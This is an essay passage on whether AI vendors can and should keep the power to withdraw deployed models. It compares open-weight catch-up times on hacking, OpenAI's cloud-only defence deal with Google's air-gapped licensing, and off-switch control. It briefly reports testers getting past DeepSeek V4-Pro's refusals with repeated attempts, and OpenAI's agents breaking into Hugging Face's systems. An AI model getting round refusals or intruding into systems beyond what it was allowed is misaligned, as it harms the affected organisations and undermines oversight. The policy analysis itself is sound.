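The argument is much weaker for faults, because a phone model has so many copies. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in a million answers, and answers one question a day on each of 100 million phones. It would give 100 dangerous answers a day. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, a system update would reduce that to about 85 a day after a week, and a server-side flag would reduce it to about 15. The harm also depends on what apps let the model do. A small model that can send messages or make payments could cause more damage than a large one that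 only summarises text.

For a model of this size, a vendor can reasonably do without locked hardware and expiry dates, but it needs a fast way to switch off features and replace the model.

### How quickly open models catch up

The decision is harder for frontier models because open-weight models are close behind them. Epoch reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

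The gap on hacking may be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on the simulated networks as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

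Epoch's own estimate for hacking, published in October, is 6 to 7 months. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model that nobody can withdraw, could produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

These gaps are short compared with a yearly licence. If a customer receives a frontier model on the day of its release, the first licence expires in month 12, even if the vendor decides to withdraw the model earlier. By then, an open-weight model of similar general ability will have been available for about eight months, based on Epoch's average gap. One of similar hacking ability will have been available for five to eight months, based on AISI's figures. The vendor can still enforce the expiry, but a hacker could already have downloaded a comparable open-weight model.

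A shorter lease lets the vendor stop the model sooner, but this gains time only if the vendor discovers the danger early. If the customer renews a 30-day lease daily, a vendor that discovers the danger after one month can stop the model by the end of the second. By AISI's figures, that is two to five months before open models catch up.

The gap could also be wider than these estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four, still less than a year. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's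 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A vendor should compare its own model with the best open-weight one, because an average doesn't settle the decision for a particular model. Google's documentation for its connected on-premises product lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 140 points on Epoch's index in May. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 152, so someone who stole Gemini 2.5 Flash would have had a lower-scoring model than one they could download for free. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 157, so a stolen copy could have given the thief capabilities that weren't yet freely available.

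OpenAI seems to have made a similar distinction in August 2025. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b (141 points) and two days later released GPT-5 (150 points) only as a hosted model.

This calculation is useless if someone copies a frontier model from a customer's server and publishes it, because an equally capable open model is available that day. For the newest models, preventing copying therefore matters even more than keeping the lease short.

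Withdrawing a model can still be useful after open models have caught up with it. If a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applications, the bank needs to replace it, and the existence of an equally capable open-weight model doesn't help the applicants. A vendor may also want to stop a customer that uses its model to spy on people. The customer could switch to an open-weight model, but it would have to rebuild and test its software around the new model, and it would lose the vendor's support. The delay and expense might stop some customers, but they wouldn't stop a determined government.

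### OpenAI stays in the cloud, Google licenses air-gapped sites

OpenAI and Google have made different choices for the same customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026, updated 2 March) confirms that the company will supply models for classified work only through the cloud, and not on edge devices, meaning equipment in the field such as drones.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. It wants to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which it believes would need a model on board. It also wants to check for itself that the Department respects its limits. It plans to do this by running and updating classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also work with the government.

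Cloud deployment also makes it easier to withdraw a dangerous model, though OpenAI doesn't list this among its reasons for choosing it. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. That threat is more credible if the model runs on servers where OpenAI has some control.

Cloud hosting doesn't guarantee the vendor this control, which depends on who operates the servers and the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't see or disable Claude on its partners' platforms once the model was in a classified environment. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself, but it doesn't say whose cloud it uses or whether its staff could shut the model down without the government's help. A cloud-only rule also doesn't fully prevent the use of a model in autonomous weapons, because a weapon with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in the cloud. However, the contract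 bars the models from independently directing such weapons wherever law or Department policy requires human control.

OpenAI hasn't applied the condition to all its government work. Its earlier deployment at Los Alamos ran on the laboratory's own supercomputer, though the work there was scientific and the risk arguably smaller.

Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Its air-gapped cloud was already authorised to handle US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified settings for "all lawful use", as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's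 request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

Both companies say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" under its agreement. According to The Next Web, Google also can't see the questions, answers or resulting decisions on air-gapped classified networks. Google employees had written to the company that the only way to rule out a connection to such harms was to refuse all classified work.

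Under Google's standard terms for air-gapped sites, Google's operators run the installations that hold its most capable models, which weakens this criticism somewhat. Whether the same arrangement applies to the Pentagon isn't public. If it does, those operators might be able to remove a faulty version of Gemini, but they couldn't stop misuse they never saw.

OpenAI's condition is better for a vendor that wants to enforce limits on use. Google's serves customers that cannot use a cloud service, and it is easier to justify when open-weight models are nearly as capable as the version Google delivers.

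### Who should control the off switch?

Safety researchers want vendors to keep the power to withdraw models because nobody can find every danger before release. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely mostly on safeguards trained into the model, and these may not help much. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers usually got past the refusal with only a few more attempts.

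Speed is another reason to keep a model on the vendor's servers. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A vendor that can stop a dangerous model quickly gives the hospital more time to adapt. A vendor might also be willing to release a useful model sooner if it knew it could correct a mistake.

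The same switch lets the vendor stop a customer's work. A hospital that loses its model mid-shift may harm patients, even if the vendor had a good reason to disable it. The vendor could also be wrong about the danger, go bankrupt, or use the switch to pressure the customer in a price dispute. A government that buys from abroad has to consider that the vendor's own government might order a shutdown. Anyone who stole the vendor's signing keys might be able to disable every customer's model at once.

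AISI, which supports safeguards on closed models, says one benefit of open-weight models is that providers can't change or discontinue them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and it didn't need the developer's approval to do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help others fend off millions more. Papadatos considers this claim overstated.

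In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They favour a different way to limit AI's power, using the kinds of controls that organisations already use for other technology, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs. For example, a hospital could let a model read patient records but not change prescriptions. If the model went wrong, a doctor would have a chance to notice before a patient received the wrong drug.

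These controls suit an air-gapped site well because the customer's staff can operate them without a message from the vendor. They also reduce the harm during the months when an expired or faulty version might still be running. Narayanan and Kapoor object to depending on central control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which argues that efforts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences across society. A vendor's off switch is such a chokepoint, and it fails against any copy that has escaped.

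The case for relying on ordinary controls depends partly on having time to prepare. In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and describes the world as "on track" to prepare for catastrophic risks, with work still to do. If models' hacking ability keeps jumping as it did in April 2026, hospitals and small companies may not get decades to prepare. Ordinary controls also work only if the organisation running the model wants them. They protect a careful hospital from a faulty model, but they don't stop a customer from removing them to misuse the model, or a thief from running a stolen copy without them.

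A vendor and a careful customer could agree to let the customer's staff control the off switch, instead of the vendor controlling it remotely. They would agree in advance on the dangers that would oblige the staff to use it, and keep an approved older model ready to take over. A hospital, for example, would then lose some quality instead of its whole service, and the vendor could enforce the agreement in court. If the vendor doesn't trust the customer to keep the agreement, and the model is well ahead of anything the customer could download, the vendor should keep the model on its own servers.
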